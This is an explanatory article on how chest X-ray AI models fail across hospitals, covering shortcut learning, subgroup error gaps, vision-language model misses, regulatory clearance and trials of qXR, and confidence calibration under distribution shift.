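Training and testing within one hospital would not have removed the problem. A network correctly classified all 6,254 images as coming from either Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%).

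Researchers tried to remove such cues. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a network to ignore whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Patients too ill to stand are usually X-rayed from front to back with a portable machine, so the view is a clue to how sick someone is. Ignoring it improved results at an outside hospital, but developers can remove a cue this way only after they recognise it.

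Chest radiographs still carry signs of the hospital that produced them. In 2025, Rafferty and Rajan found that a network could tell four public datasets apart almost perfectly, even when they used only back-to-front images to rule out the direction of the X-ray as a cue. When they trained seven network designs on each dataset and tested them on the other three, F1 scores and average precision fell substantially.

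### Pneumothorax models and the chest drain

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. It can kill within hours if untreated. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and then take more X-rays to check progress. The reports on these later X-rays still mention the pneumothorax, so labelling software marks the images as positive. As a result, many positive images in the training set show a chest drain. The tube is thick and obvious, while the edge of a collapsed lung is a faint line, so a network can reduce its training loss by detecting the tube.

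In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined the errors of a well-known network on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

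The weaker score, for patients without a drain, matters for diagnosis because an emergency department needs help with patients who are not yet diagnosed or treated. Patients with a drain already have a diagnosis and treatment. More accurate labels might not have revealed the problem, because many patients with drains do have a pneumothorax. Finding it required separating the positive cases by whether the patient had a drain, which the dataset did not record.

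### COVID-19 models that learned the data source

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Few images of the new disease existed, so the teams often took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and negative X-rays from ChestX-ray14.

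Knowing that an image came from Mount Sinai had helped predict pneumonia, but here the source gave the diagnosis exactly, because all the images of sick patients came from one collection and all those of healthy patients came from another. Anything that distinguished the collections, such as an arrow drawn on a published figure, therefore also distinguished sick patients from healthy ones. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

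Networks trained on the Spanish data did equally badly when tested on the other data, even though the Spanish data came from a single region, which should have made its sources more alike. The team also tried simpler networks and relabelled the Spanish images so that only those with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The gap remained in both cases, so excessive network size and a different definition of the disease are less likely explanations.

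The team tested the shortcut directly by swapping the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker from the positive image raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results come from single examples, but they show that details with no medical meaning could reverse the network's answer.

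DeGrave and colleagues also showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If either is related to disease at both sites, a model can rely on it and still score well in external validation. A good external score therefore does not prove that the model has learned to recognise the disease, although a poor one is good evidence of a problem.

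These models probably harmed few patients, because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, though perhaps only for research.

More careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists compiled. It found neither shortcut in three datasets that medical professionals had compiled.

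*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* (2021) followed a COVID-19 model trained on a large set of local and international images. Before launch, its AUC was 0.80 on later images from its own hospital group, and 0.76 and 0.72 at two outside institutions. In live use at 12 hospitals in the group, the AUC was 0.70 and stayed there for 19 weeks. The AUC fell much less than DeGrave and colleagues found, but it was still slightly lower in live use than in either external test.

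### Uneven errors between groups of patients

Models can also make more errors on some groups of patients than on others. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained models on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and measured how often they labelled a sick patient as having no finding. The models made this error more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and those on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. In a screening queue, such an error could delay care for people who already have less access to it. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) likewise found lower accuracy for under-represented age and sex groups.

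Whether a remedy will work depends on what causes the accuracy gap between groups. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, point out that an apparent gap may reflect a different mix of diseases in each group. The shortcuts described above can also create a gap. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) links the difference in pneumothorax accuracy between men and women to chest drains. Models gave higher scores to images with drains for both sexes, whether or not a pneumothorax was present.

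Suppose a model finds 90% of pneumothorax cases with a chest drain and 60% of those without, regardless of sex. If 80% of the men's cases have drains but 60% of the women's do, recall is 84% for men and 78% for women. A developer could close this gap by lowering the alarm threshold for women. At another hospital, where drains are equally common in both sexes, the same adjustment would create a gap, with more false alarms for women. Training the model to recognise an untreated pneumothorax would help at both hospitals.

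Yang and colleagues (2024) used several training methods to reduce gaps in error rates between patient groups at the hospital that supplied the data, but the improvements often did not carry over to other hospitals. Models that encoded less information about patients' age, sex and race tended to be fairer at new sites. A hospital therefore has good reason to check error rates by group on its own patients, even if the developer has already reduced the gaps elsewhere.

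### A Thai model at 13 hospitals

The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from Thailand. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for nine conditions, developed from 874,858 X-rays taken at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok. It was tested on 19,871 held-out images from Siriraj and 5,992 images from 13 hospitals across the country. Radiologists checked every test label, which avoids many of the errors in labels taken from reports.

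| | Siriraj | 13 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC | 0.994 | 0.970 |
| Mean recall | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| Mean specificity | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Recall for atelectasis | 91.1% | 66.9% |
| Recall for nodules (small round spots) | 92.3% | 74.7% |

An AUC of 0.970 is far above any in Zech and colleagues' experiment, so a model can keep most of its ability to rank patients at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. But errors changed much more than AUC did. The share of cases that the model missed more than doubled, from 7.6% to 17.8%, and the false-alarm rate nearly tripled, from 1.4% to 4.1%. If one patient in twenty had a nodule, the precision of nodule alarms would fall from 64% to 42%.

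Chamveha and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the alarm threshold, which they had chosen using Siriraj's images, rather than to a weaker ability to separate sick from healthy patients. The threshold can explain only part of the problem, because a misplaced threshold alone would have lowered either recall or specificity, and both fell for all nine conditions. A new threshold could recover some of the missed cases, but it would also cause still more false alarms.

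The average over 13 hospitals may also conceal a bad one. If each hospital supplied the same number of cases, twelve with a recall of 85% and one with 49% would give the same 82.2% as thirteen with identical results. Chamveha and colleagues report no figures for individual hospitals, nor how they chose the hospitals or images. Even if the model had done well at all 13, and they were a random sample, a tester could be 95% confident only that it would do badly at fewer than 21% of similar hospitals:

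(1 − 0.21)¹³ ≈ 0.05

"Similar" here means Thai, since the whole sample comes from Thailand. Tuberculosis is common there, and in a country where it is rare, most of the model's tuberculosis alarms could be false. The developers also trained the model only on adults who could have a standard back-to-front X-ray, and they excluded portable images. About 80% of the Mount Sinai images whose type was recorded were portable, so the Thai results are a poor guide to how the model would perform at Mount Sinai. The same team found earlier that adapting a model to Thai patients improved its accuracy in Thailand, which suggests that a Thai model might need similar adaptation abroad.

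The pneumothorax result needs particular caution. The model found 89% of the 47 cases at the 13 hospitals, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 77% to 95%. Chamveha and colleagues do not say how many of those patients had drains.

They also report that the model agreed with radiologists in 93.6% of cases. That figure includes 856 cases in which the radiologist had to add a finding the model had missed. The two agreed completely in 79%. The images came from Siriraj, so the result is not evidence about new hospitals. Three of the six authors work for Perceptra, the company behind the model, which makes an independent test at named hospitals more valuable.

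### Vision-language models

Newer models link images with text, so they can look for a disease without a separate classifier trained for it. Fytas and colleagues tested several that turn an X-ray and a phrase such as "persistent atelectasis" into lists of numbers, v and t. The score for a disease is the greatest similarity between the image and any phrase that describes it:

score = max over phrases of (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

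The models had been trained on MIMIC-CXR's images and reports, so the Cambridge X-rays were an external test. The models' ranking also changed depending on whether they were scored against image labels or report labels, so even with training on text, the results still depended on how the correct answer was defined.

Other vision-language models answer questions in sentences. Kale and Bajwa tested five with freely available weights on 6,048 questions about ChestX-ray14 images. Each question asked whether the X-ray showed a particular finding, and the correct answer was yes for half of them. They excluded one model from the detailed comparison because it answered no to nearly every question. Of the four models in the table, Qwen2.5-VL is general-purpose and the other three have medical training. Every row except the last shows recall.

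| Finding | MedGemma | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 95% | 63% | 48% | 2% |
| Enlarged heart | 74% | 51% | 12% | 29% |
| Fluid around the lung | 79% | 70% | 1% | 0% |
| Pneumothorax | 38% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 70% | 62% | 53% | 52% |

MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy but missed most cases of pneumothorax. It had high recall for atelectasis but also reported it on 68% of the images without it. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 pneumothoraces, and their explanations described the signs of a collapsed lung and then reported them as absent. A doctor could not tell from one of these fluent answers that the model never detected the condition.

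Kale and Bajwa checked several possible causes. Neither higher-resolution images nor any of four ways of asking the question helped Qwen2.5-VL. A version ten times larger found only 4% of the pneumothorax cases. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal numbers could detect the condition to some extent, so those numbers contained some of the relevant information, but the models' answers did not reflect it.

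When the test was repeated on SIIM-ACR, a dataset in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, the two models again missed all 432, including the largest. Wrong labels are therefore an unlikely explanation. However, SIIM-ACR's images also come from the NIH collection, so the result is weaker evidence about other hospitals than it may seem.

The better models were not ready to work alone either. On SIIM-ACR, Lingshu detected 86% of pneumothorax cases and raised false alarms on 25% of the other images, while MedGemma detected 47% with false alarms on 5%. If one patient in a hundred had a pneumothorax, only about 3% of Lingshu's alarms and 9% of MedGemma's would be correct. Lingshu might still be the better choice for deciding which X-rays a radiologist should read first, since a missed case can be fatal and a false alarm takes a few minutes to check.

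Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but only Lingshu reported pneumothorax reliably enough to be useful, so medical training alone does not explain which models failed. MedGemma did better at its larger size, finding 57% of cases instead of 38%. Kale and Bajwa did not test the leading commercial models, which are much more capable in general and may do better. A hospital considering one would still need to know its recall and specificity for each disease on the hospital's own X-rays.

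## Chest radiograph software in clinics: approval, trials and monitoring

To find a product's recall and specificity, a hospital will usually start with what the regulator has published. Regulators mostly judge whether software recognises disease in stored images, but patients benefit only if the software's findings change their treatment. The history of qXR, a chest X-ray product from the Indian company Qure.ai, covers both detection and patient benefit. European and American regulators have cleared versions of it, and English hospitals have used it in a large randomised trial.

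### How qXR reached the market

Putha, Tadepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Reliably Report Chest X-Rays?*, trained the qXR software on 2.3 million X-rays. Its AUC for separating abnormal from normal X-rays was 0.92 on 2,000 other images, judged against the majority view of three radiologists, and 0.86 on 100,000 images, judged against written reports. The company announced in *qXR Becomes First AI-Based Chest X-ray Interpretation Tool to Receive CE Certification* (2018) that the software had the CE mark, which allows sale in Europe. The paper appeared seven weeks later, in July 2018, so hospitals could buy the software before they could read its main accuracy study.

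The EU later tightened its rules, and *Qure.ai Awarded EU MDR Certification for Its AI solutions* (2023) announced approval under the newer Medical Device Regulation in Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes. An independent certification company reviews the clinical evidence for software in this class, but the EU does not require a public summary of that evidence, and American documents are more informative.

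The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared qXR in parts, each for a narrow task, through the 510(k) route. This route requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, but not that patients receive treatment sooner or live longer.

| Product and date | Task | Test of the software alone | Test with doctors | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
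| qXR-PTX-PE, August 2023 | Flags pneumothorax and fluid around the lung for earlier reading | 613 X-rays for pneumothorax, 1,070 for fluid | None reported | Number of hospitals, results with and without chest drains |
| qXR-LN, December 2023 | Marks lung nodules of 6–30 mm | 40 sites in eight states | Yes | Number of X-rays, number of doctors |
| qXR-Detect, January 2026 | Marks suspicious areas in six broad categories | Mostly US images, from 40 states | 18 doctors, 301 X-rays | Number of X-rays in the software-only test, results by disease |

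For the first of these products, FDA records a pass mark, an AUC above 0.95, whereas the US accreditation scheme for satellite-image models has published none. The software achieved an AUC of 0.989 for pneumothorax, with a recall of 94.5% and a specificity of 96.4%. The test used X-rays from American hospitals that had supplied no training data, which made it meaningful because only 3.9% of the training images came from the United States and 74% came from India. In the test, 93% of the alarms were correct, but a third of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax. If one patient in a hundred had the condition, 21% of the alarms would be correct.

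The nodule summary from FDA (2023) gives a recall of 93.8% and a specificity of 81.1% per X-ray. The width of the confidence intervals suggests that the test had roughly 160 X-rays with nodules and 300 without. That is enough for a fair overall estimate, but with 40 sites, it averages only about four X-rays with nodules per site, too few to reveal a site where the software fails.

For the newest product, FDA (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 radiologists, emergency doctors and family doctors read the same X-rays with and without the software, at least 28 days apart. With the software, their recall rose from 89.0% to 93.4% and their specificity from 55.6% to 62.2%. The doctors knew they were in a test, and no patient's care depended on their answers. The six categories also combine very different conditions, so a hospital cannot tell from the "lung" score how often the software finds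 an early cancer.

### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

The LungIMPACT trial measured what happened to patients. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. The qXR software processed all of them. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so they could report those first. On the other days, staff reported X-rays in the usual order but could still see the software's marks.

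| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancers were no less advanced at diagnosis. AuntMinnieEurope's *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing* described a more promising interim analysis from 2024, with CT scans at 27 days instead of 32, but the full data did not show this gain.

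AI prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays saved 13 hours, or roughly 1%, of a process that took about 1,100 hours. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* that the bottleneck was "everything that happens next", such as the CT appointment and the clinic slot. National guidance recommends a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 scans in the trial met that limit.

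The trial included 558 lung cancers, too few to rule out diagnosis about a week sooner. The 95% confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The estimate for CT scans is more precise, with an interval from 7% shorter to 2% longer.

An earlier trial without AI suggests that faster follow-up was missing. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers reported on X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial changed what happened to the patient as well as the order of the queue, but it included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

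Both groups in LungIMPACT had the software, so the trial does not show whether having it is better than not having it. Some of its results suggest a possible benefit. In 53 of the cancer patients, the software marked something abnormal and the radiology report did not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found an abnormality. A second look at such X-rays might have led to earlier treatment.

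Second looks would take a lot of work, though. The software and the report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30%. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended some action for 4,994, or 19%. The published abstract gives 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 X-rays nobody reviewed. On the X-rays with disagreements, the software raised 458 pneumothorax alarms, of which 11 were correct. Its precision across the whole trial was probably higher, since this count leaves out X-rays on which the software and the report fully agreed, but it was far below the 93% in the FDA test.

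### Glasgow's test of the alarm thresholds

A second British study, RADICAL, used qXR in Glasgow. Its hospitals started using the software at different times, in random order, following a design that McConnachie, Germeni and colleagues (2024) set out in advance. The University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* reports 87,000 X-rays from nine hospitals and lists four papers as still being written. The university has shown that the software can run inside normal hospital systems, but it has not yet published results on whether patients got scans or diagnoses sooner.

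Duncan, Dudman and colleagues published the study's technical results in October 2026 in *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*. They examined how well qXR picks out X-rays that should prompt an urgent cancer referral. The software gives separate scores for findings such as "nodule" and "cavity" but none for urgent referral, so someone has to decide which scores should raise an alarm. Two local radiologists and the company chose five findings, and the company set a threshold for each. Duncan and colleagues then fitted their own combination of scores to 1,902 local X-rays and compared the two approaches on 979 others.

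| Setting | Recall | Specificity | X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | 42.9% | 91.6% | 11.1% |
| Local combination, best balance | 83.1% | 81.3% | 23.8% |
| Local combination, limited workload | 59.7% | 91.6% | 12.5% |

At the same specificity, the local combination's sensitivity for suspicious X-rays was 17 percentage points higher. It used the scores for consolidation, nodule, cavity and, surprisingly, tuberculosis. Duncan and colleagues do not think the patients had tuberculosis, but suggest that images labelled as tuberculosis in the company's training data look like those Glasgow radiologists consider suspicious for cancer.

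Even the locally chosen threshold flagged a larger share of X-rays in another group of patients in the same city. The team had set the limited-workload threshold to flag 15% of X-rays, but it flagged 26% of 983 older X-rays, most of them from hospital inpatients. A department that had planned its staffing around 15% would have had about 70% more flagged X-rays than expected.

Radiologists set the correct answers in this study without seeing patients' histories or earlier X-rays. They may have marked old scars or known tumours as urgent, so the recall figures measure detection of suspicious appearances, not of confirmed cancer.

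### Trials in which software helped

A Korean trial gave better results for the software. According to AJMC's *Randomized Prospective Trial Suggests AI Improves Lung Cancer Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 10,476 people at a health-check centre to have their X-rays read with or without AI. Radiologists found nodules that needed follow-up in 0.59% of the AI group and 0.25% of the other. Eight people in the AI group turned out to have malignant nodules, compared with none in the other. This is evidence that the software helps radiologists find more cancers, but it comes from one centre with three radiologists and does not show that anyone lived longer.

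*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a recent prospective study in which 20 radiologists edited full reports drafted by a small model. Reading time fell by 18%, and reports scored higher for quality. A majority of an expert panel preferred the AI-assisted report in 54% of cases. Saving time can help a department with a backlog, but it may not shorten patients' waits, as LungIMPACT found.

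### Why a radiologist with a model can do worse than the model alone

The largest experiments suggest that a second opinion from software can do harm. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, showed X-rays to 180 radiologists, sometimes with a model's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The model alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the history did. Confident predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy, but uncertain ones reduced it.

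Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and wrongly treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. For example, a patient might have a 5% chance of pneumonia before the X-ray, which is odds of 1 to 19. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and multiplies the odds by six, for a probability of 24%. If the model's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence and the probability should stay at 24%. A radiologist who multiplies by six again arrives at 65%.

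The first mistake is enough to make the pair less accurate than the model. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the model is right 90% of the time and the radiologist 80%, and that their errors are independent. They are then both right in 72% of cases, only the model is right in 18%, and only the radiologist is right in 8%. If a is the share of the 18% in which the radiologist gives way, and b is the share of the 8% in which the radiologist holds firm, then:

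accuracy of the pair = 72% + 18% × a + 8% × b

A radiologist who settles disagreements with the model by tossing a coin scores 85%, which is better than working alone but worse than the model. To beat the model, the radiologist must be able to tell when it is wrong. For example, a radiologist who accepts the model's answer in 80% of the disagreements where it is right must reject it in more than 45% of those where it is wrong.

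The effect of AI assistance differs between radiologists, and nobody has found a simple way to predict it. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists and 15 findings. Years of experience, specialism and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than strong ones. The model's errors mattered more, because wrong predictions pulled radiologists away from correct answers. A hospital therefore cannot assume that it will get most of the benefit by giving the software only to junior staff.

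Newer experiments are smaller and often more favourable. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* found improvements in all six groups it tested, from junior radiographers to qualified radiologists. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, a senior radiologist counted 600 findings in a set of X-rays and the software marked 730. Two young radiologists, who had reported 406 and 452 on their own, added only 43 and 50 after seeing the software's output. They may have rejected correct findings, but some of their caution was probably justified, since the software marked 173 nodules and the senior radiologist only 92.

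The choice of test cases can also hide how software errors mislead doctors. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that, after the software alerted them, emergency doctors ordered a CT scan in about two-thirds of the subtle cases they had first missed. Every software output in that experiment was correct, so the doctors had no chance to be misled. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit would be smaller if the software made a normal share of errors.

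Because of the two mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that giving each case to either a radiologist or the model is usually better than giving it to both. One example of this division is software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist.

### Reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist

Most of these systems label an X-ray normal only when they find almost no sign of disease, and leave the rest to a radiologist. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022) tested this on 9,579 X-rays from Finnish primary care. The software correctly labelled 1,692 as normal, which was 36% of the normal X-rays and 18% of the total. It also labelled nine X-rays with significant findings as normal, including four with slightly enlarged hearts and one with a small amount of fluid around a lung. Its recall for abnormal X-rays was 99.8%.

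In a Danish study of 1,529 hospital patients, a similar system found 99.1% of abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% of the normal ones. According to the Radiological Society of North America, its one critical miss was a subtle pneumonia in a 44-year-old man, which the original radiology report had also missed. It is fairer to compare the software with actual human performance than with perfection, and it did well by that standard in these two studies. But both studies used old X-rays, and no patient in either was sent home based on the software's reading alone.

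The amount of work saved depends on the patients. A clinic that mostly X-rays healthy people could clear many more images than a hospital ward. It also depends on how "normal" is defined. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that studies disagree about whether to count old scars and harmless variations as normal. They add that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray, and software that analyses only the image would not take that history into account.

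The law differs between places. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, has a CE mark for software that issues such reports by itself. UK radiation rules require a human to sign off each report, so Nash and colleagues consider the practice illegal there at present. The FDA's clearances for qXR's nodule and pneumothorax products exclude using them to rule out disease. Patients are also wary of autonomous AI. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, only 5% of respondents supported it, though 80% supported AI in radiology.

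Once radiologists stop reading these X-rays, they also stop noticing the software's mistakes. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample. Such an audit would catch common errors but could easily miss rare, serious ones. Suppose the software clears 17,000 X-rays a year, ten times as many as in the Finnish study, and radiologists check 5% of them, or 850. If one cleared X-ray in 5,000 shows a cancer, the chance that the audit includes at least one is:

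1 − (1 − 1/5,000)⁸⁵⁰ ≈ 16%

Matching all cleared X-rays with later cancer diagnoses would find more of these errors, though only after the delay had occurred.

### Tests and updates after approval

A hospital can test software on its own patients before relying on it. In Greater Manchester, seven hospital trusts ran a rival product, Annalise Enterprise CXR, in "shadow mode", where it processed real X-rays without affecting care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* compared its output on 1,282 X-rays from patients with lung cancer and 13,802 consecutive X-rays from family doctors' patients. The team used the results to decide which of 124 possible findings should make an X-ray urgent. The final setting had a recall of 95.9% and an estimated specificity of 79.1%. All the cancers in this test were visible on the X-ray, so the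 recall for all lung cancers would be lower.

Approved software can also change. FDA's clearance of qXR-Detect includes a plan that lets the company retrain the model on new images, or replace the network's image-processing part with a different design, without a new application. Each new version must do at least as well as the old one on a fixed test, and the company must notify users. The public summary does not give the numerical limits.

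Planned updates let patients benefit from improvements without waiting for another review. They also create work for hospitals that have adjusted the software locally. Glasgow's combination relies on scores from version 4.0. If a new version were more accurate overall but gave lower scores for tuberculosis, using the old weights could mean missing more suspicious X-rays. A sensible hospital would keep its local test images and test every new version on them before switching.

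Registries could help hospitals learn from each other, but existing ones contain little about performance. The Royal College of Radiologists keeps a British register of AI products. Its entry for qXR, last updated in November 2023, lists a hospital trust in Lincolnshire as a user, but the product version field is empty.

Regulators mostly rely on manufacturers to report problems. In the EU, makers of Class IIb devices must report serious incidents within 15 days and update a safety report every year. The EU's AI Act classes such software as high-risk, although in December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's separate requirements. In June 2025, Britain introduced stricter rules on monitoring devices in use. The FDA issued draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their life, and in September it asked for public comments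 on how to measure their performance in practice. None of these measures requires hospitals to publish how accurate a product is on their own patients.

### Recalls and published evidence

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices of all kinds. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, about 6% of the total. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation. A recall often means a software correction rather than removal from the market. Devices without reported clinical testing accounted for a large share of the recalls, which suggests that testing could have caught some problems earlier.

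The low overall rate is weak evidence that the other 94% work well. A crash or a mislabelled image is obvious to users, but a missed nodule looks just like a correct "no finding" until the patient becomes ill. Even then, staff may not connect the error with the software. Nash and colleagues note that hospitals report few problems with medical devices in general.

Prospective evidence is scarce. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public documents for 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505, of which 41 were prospective and 12 randomised. In Europe, Antonissen and colleagues (2025) found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of 173 radiology products, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. This is clear progress, but a peer-reviewed study may still be a test on stored images.

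### Where radiologists are scarce

The argument for faster adoption is that patients are already coming to harm. Nash and colleagues put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30%, with about 330,000 X-rays waiting more than a month for a report. The hospitals in LungIMPACT had a median wait of two days, so the software had little time to save. A hospital with a long backlog could gain much more if it has CT scanners and clinics for the patients it identifies.

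Glasgow's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose every X-ray waits 30 days. If staff report flagged X-rays at once and their total capacity stays the same, the unflagged ones must wait longer. With a share f flagged and a recall r, the average wait for a suspicious X-ray becomes:

average wait = (1 − r) × 30 / (1 − f)

The company's thresholds would reduce the average wait from 30 days to about 19, and the local combination with limited workload would reduce it to about 14. Most of the gain comes from using the software at all, and local adjustment saves another five or six days. But the suspicious X-rays that the software misses, which are the majority at the company's thresholds, would wait about 34 days, four more than before.

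This supports using the software early to sort a long queue, as long as a radiologist still reads every X-ray. The hospital can start with the company's settings and adjust them after collecting local results. Software that clears X-rays by itself needs local testing first, because nobody may ever look at the X-rays it wrongly clears.

*Role of an Automated Deep Learning Algorithm for Reliable Screening of Abnormality* tested the qXR software at 35 centres in India. On 48,940 X-rays, it had a recall of 87.9% and a specificity of 82.9%, so it missed about one abnormal X-ray in eight. That would be a poor result compared with a good radiologist's, but where there is no radiologist it may be much better than leaving the X-ray unread. The World Health Organization has accepted since 2021 that software can replace human readers in screening adults for tuberculosis. People flagged by the software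 then have a laboratory test, which limits the harm from false alarms but not from missed cases.

There is still little evidence on general diagnosis in such places. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a planned trial of whether software helps general practitioners read X-rays where specialists are hard to reach, but the trial has no results yet. Agarwal and Yu studied radiologists, and a general practitioner with less training might gain more from correct advice but be less able to reject wrong advice.

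Local testing need not take long. If about 8% of X-rays are suspicious, as in Glasgow, 1,000 consecutive images would include about 79 suspicious ones, enough to measure a recall near 50% to within 11 percentage points. That would reveal a failure as large as the one with the company's thresholds. Finding radiologists to label the images is the harder part for a hospital that is short of them. Manchester's seven trusts shared a single test, and smaller hospitals could do the same with neighbours that have similar patients and scanners.

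## Can failures be detected before the correct answers are known?

A hospital with 1,000 labelled local X-rays can measure how well a model works there. A military unit that has just arrived in a new theatre may have many images but no labels, so it needs another warning of failure. The obvious signal to check, the model's own confidence, can be very misleading, as a US Air Force test described in 2021 shows.

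The Air Force first gave an experimental target-recognition model images from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then switched to another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, says the model was right about 25% of the time after the switch but 90% confident. If 90% was its average confidence, its expected calibration error was at least 0.65, worse than the 0.44 that satellite-pretrained networks reached under simulated cloud. Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test does not show which change caused the failure.

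### Why confidence learned in one place can fail in another

A classifier's last layer gives each class k a score z_k, and a standard formula turns the scores into confidences:

confidence in class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The temperature, T, is 1 unless someone adjusts it. Training widens the gap between the correct class's score and the others, but only on the training images. The formula compares the classes with one another and has no term for how similar the image is to those used in training. If a missile seen from above produces a high score for the wrong class, the model gives that class high confidence.

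Developers often correct confidence by choosing the T that best fits a set of labelled images. A T above 1 lowers every confidence and a T below 1 raises it. With two possible answers, for example, a T of 0.75 raises a confidence of 85% to 91%. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether this correction still works at another hospital. They trained two networks on CheXpert's X-rays from Stanford, chose T on 202 other Stanford images, and tested the networks on MIMIC-CXR's X-rays from Boston.

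Both networks had been slightly underconfident at Stanford, so the best T was below 1 for both diseases tested. In Boston, the correction raised one network's average confidence in its wrong answers about fluid around the lung from 72% to 76%. A T below 1 raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so confidence in wrong answers was bound to rise for both networks and both diseases, a result Zhang and colleagues stress. The lack of consistent improvement in calibration is more informative. In the fluid example, the expected calibration error was 0.181 both before and after the correction.

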